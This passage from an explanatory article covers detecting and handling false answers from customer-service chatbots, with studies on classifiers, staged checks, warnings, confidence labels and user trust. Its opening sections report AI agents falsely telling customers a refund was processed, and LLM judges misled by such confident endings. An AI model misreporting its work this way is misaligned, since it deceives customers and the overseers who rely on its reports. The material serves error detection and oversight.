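Advani calls the classifier "a triage signal, not an autonomous monitor", meaning that staff can use it to decide which conversations to read first. An employee who read the 100 flagged conversations would find about 50 false successes, compared with about 7 in 100 conversations picked at random. But if software reissued the refund after each flag, it would pay about half of those customers twice. Reading another 100 conversations would uncover only 12 more false successes, so it would be worthwhile only if missing one cost the company more than about eight times as much as reading a conversation.

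The classifier had an AUC of 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data, compared with 0.64 for the best LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. AUC is a fairer comparison than the share of false successes found, which exaggerates the classifier's advantage because the two were given different tests. When the judge flagged 10% of conversations, it found 13% of the false successes, but even a perfect judge could have found only about 22%, because about 45% of the conversations in its test were false successes.

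The judges did badly because confident endings such as "your refund has been processed" misled them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better when Advani removed the agent's last message, and adding a full task description did not improve its results further. The classifier depends on the vocabulary of one business, so its AUC fell to about 0.67 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business, a simpler version reached 0.79 to 0.83.

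A shop can avoid most of this guesswork for refunds by having software look for the payment in its records before the agent tells a customer that the money is on its way. Advani likewise recommends checking the records directly when errors would be serious.

### What to do with a flagged answer

Withholding is only one of the options. Each suits a different problem, as the shoe shop's chatbot shows:

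| Response | When it works well | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | A mistake would be serious and the chatbot has no reliable source | The customer gets no help |
| Rewrite it | The article says 14 days and the draft says 30 | It takes longer, and the new draft needs checking too |
| Ask the customer a question | The refund depends on whether she has worn the boots | It does not help if the shop's rules are missing |
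| Pass it to a person | The answer depends on records the chatbot can't see | Staff are expensive, and customers may have to wait |
| Show it with a label | A mistake would do little harm | The customer may ignore the label |

Asking the customer can be the best response when only one fact is missing, such as whether the boots are unworn. Withholding the answer would discard a nearly complete reply, and rewriting it could not supply the fact.

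Staff review costs more per false answer caught when fewer of the flags are right. If reading a flagged answer costs the shop £2, catching one false answer costs about £7 when 30% of the flags are right and £3 when 67% are. Staff also miss errors, as the reviewer in the hiring study did. They need to see which claim the filter flagged and the passage it used, because the whole answer may sound plausible.

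### A cheap check before a costly one

Thorough checks, such as Amazon's formal-logic tool, can keep customers waiting. A company can reduce the average delay by running a fast check on every answer and a slower one only on those that look suspicious.

DoorDash uses SafeChat to screen messages between its delivery workers and customers. People write these messages, and the system checks them for abuse, not false statements. Pereira (2025) explains in *SafeChat* that the first version had three stages. A free moderation tool cleared about 90% of messages, a fast language model examined the rest, and a slower, more precise model handled the few that still looked unsafe.

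After several months, DoorDash used about 10 million examples from this system to train its own small model, which replaced the first two stages. The small model now handles 99.8% of messages alone, usually in under 0.3 seconds. The rest can take up to 3 seconds. Even if the first group took 0.3 seconds each and the rest took 3 seconds, the average delay would be about 0.31 seconds.

The precise model scores a message from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content, so DoorDash can match its response to the severity. It may block the message, let the worker cancel the delivery without a penalty, or refer a serious or repeated case to its safety staff. Pereira reports that low- and medium-severity incidents have fallen by 50% since the launch, but does not give the number of incidents or say how DoorDash ruled out other causes.

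A shop could use the same design to check facts. Suppose its fast check flags 95% of false answers and 20% of correct ones, and its slow check flags 90% of false answers and 10% of correct ones. The shop withholds an answer only if both checks flag it. If 5% of answers are false and the two checks make independent errors, the results would be:

| | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False answers flagged | 95% | 86% |
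| Correct answers flagged | 20% | 2% |
| Flagged answers that are false | 20% | 69% |

The slow check would run on only 24% of the answers. But it can't catch errors that the fast check passes, so the fast check should flag anything doubtful, even if that causes many false alarms. A shop would probably have to send far more than 0.2% of its answers to the slow check, because a wrong refund period looks just like a right one, whereas abuse is rare and often obvious from a few words.

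DoorDash also tested its checks before they took effect. It ran an image checker in the background for two weeks and reviewed the results by hand, then rejected it because it raised many false alarms. DoorDash had its voice system flag calls for staff to review before allowing it to end any. A shop could measure its filter's false-positive rate in the same way, without withholding any answers.

### Do people notice that an assistant is wrong?

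A label leaves customers to decide whether to rely on an answer, so it reduces harm only if it stops them from relying on false ones. In the refund example, showing a flagged answer without a label causes an average harm of 2.7 (0.3 × 9), while withholding it causes 0.7 (0.7 × 1). To do better than withholding, a label would have to make about three-quarters of customers disregard a false answer, even if it never made anyone disregard a correct one.

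Customers who use a chatbot regularly might learn how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* People answered 30 hard questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. In the early conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group.

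When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, advisers with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for advisers that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned to distrust the bad advisers.

The shoe shop's customers are closer to the group without feedback, since they may not discover a mistake until the shop refuses a return. But the bad advisers in the experiments had instructions to argue for wrong answers, which probably made them more persuasive than a short support reply with an accidental error. Also, all the participants in the first experiment were students.

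Wrong advice can also make people less aware of their own ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happened even when people had an incentive to be accurate. According to PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, 3,132 people in five experiments answered difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's shirts. With AI advice, people were right a third as often as without it, but more than twice as confident.

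### Warnings and confidence labels

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 users, 16% wanted clear warnings about uncertainty and 20% suggested that chatbots should consistently cite sources. The evidence that warnings change what people do is much weaker than the evidence that people want them.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to false answers while trying to complete a task. It distinguishes between whether people suspect an answer, whether they check it, and whether they rely on it. All 18 studies in the review's table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined suspicion. So when a warning fails, it is often unclear whether people ignored it or tried to check the answer and couldn't.

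General warnings had the weakest and most mixed results. In one study, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not significantly change whether medical students took ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses. In another, an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. Describing where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. A shop could try "This assistant sometimes misses the exceptions for sale items" instead of a general notice. None of the studies compared kinds of content, so they do not show whether customers would check a price more carefully than a film recommendation.

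A European study of shopping assistants also found little benefit from disclosure. Sayyed Khawar Abbas of Corvinus University of Budapest led the research, which Nordqvist (2026) describes in *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust*. The researchers interviewed 25 consumers who had encountered false AI output while shopping. They then asked 590 people in the same 15 countries to read about an assistant that gave either an accurate or a hallucinated recommendation. Some also saw a notice about how the system worked.

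People who read the hallucinated recommendation scored 4.48 on average on a measure of how far the assistant fell short of their expectations, compared with 2.18 for the others. The randomly assigned notice did not significantly reduce this effect. People who lost more trust were less inclined to buy the product or use the assistant again, but the study measured trust and intentions in the same survey, so it cannot show that one caused the other. The participants were self-selected English speakers reacting to an error in a written scenario, and real customers may not notice such an error.

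Confidence labels are more specific than a general warning, but people disagree about what they mean. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), eight chatbot users discussed possible designs. Some thought a percentage was the chance the answer was correct, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean the chatbot had already double-checked. Participants could accept a correct answer labelled "low confidence", but a wrong answer labelled "high confidence" would seriously damage their trust.

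Warren and colleagues tested confidence and source indicators on 5,151 people, using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The indicators slightly changed how people saw the chatbot before they learned whether its answer was correct, and had no lasting effect afterwards. The effect beforehand is more relevant to a shop, since customers usually have to act before they know whether an answer is correct. But the experiment measured impressions such as trust and perceived accuracy, so it does not show whether the indicators led to better decisions.

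*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research in which confidence scores made people's trust more realistic but not their decisions more accurate. People could not tell which of the answers with similar scores were wrong.

Highlighting the doubtful words is more precise. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which highlighting made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for finding uncertain passages, warns that readers may assume somebody has checked everything that isn't highlighted. This danger is greatest for errors that a model repeats every time, which the method tends not to highlight.

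### Explanations that persuade and passages that help

If a company asks the model to explain its answer so that customers can judge it, the explanation may be persuasive but inaccurate. In *HELM*, Mehta (2026) had 12 specialists in film, books and food rate recommendation systems in 847 scenarios. Software separately checked the systems' explanations against information about each item.

| System | Experts' rating for faithfulness (out of 5) | Accuracy in the automatic check |
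|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.02 | 81.7% |
| Conventional recommender with prewritten explanations | 3.78 | 97.1% |
| Llama-3.1 | 3.58 | 76.2% |
| P5, an older language-model recommender | 3.45 | 84.3% |

The experts rated GPT-4 highest for faithfulness even though the prewritten explanations were much more accurate. Mehta says 18.3% of GPT-4's explanations contained factual errors, but the paper's formula measures the share of claims the software could verify, so some of the 18.3% may be claims it could not check. The models are also old, and customers might judge the explanations differently from experts. Still, the experts should have been better than most customers at spotting errors about films, books and restaurants.

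Source text seems to help people check answers more than an explanation does. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers that contained known errors, using either the full document, passages a search tool selected from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People worked faster with the passages than with the full document, and about as accurately. The explanations were also quick to use, but people trusted them too much and made more mistakes, especially when the answers were long.

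The shoe shop could therefore show the relevant sentence from its refund article below each answer. If the chatbot wrote "30 days" and the filter missed the error, the customer could still see "within 14 days of delivery".
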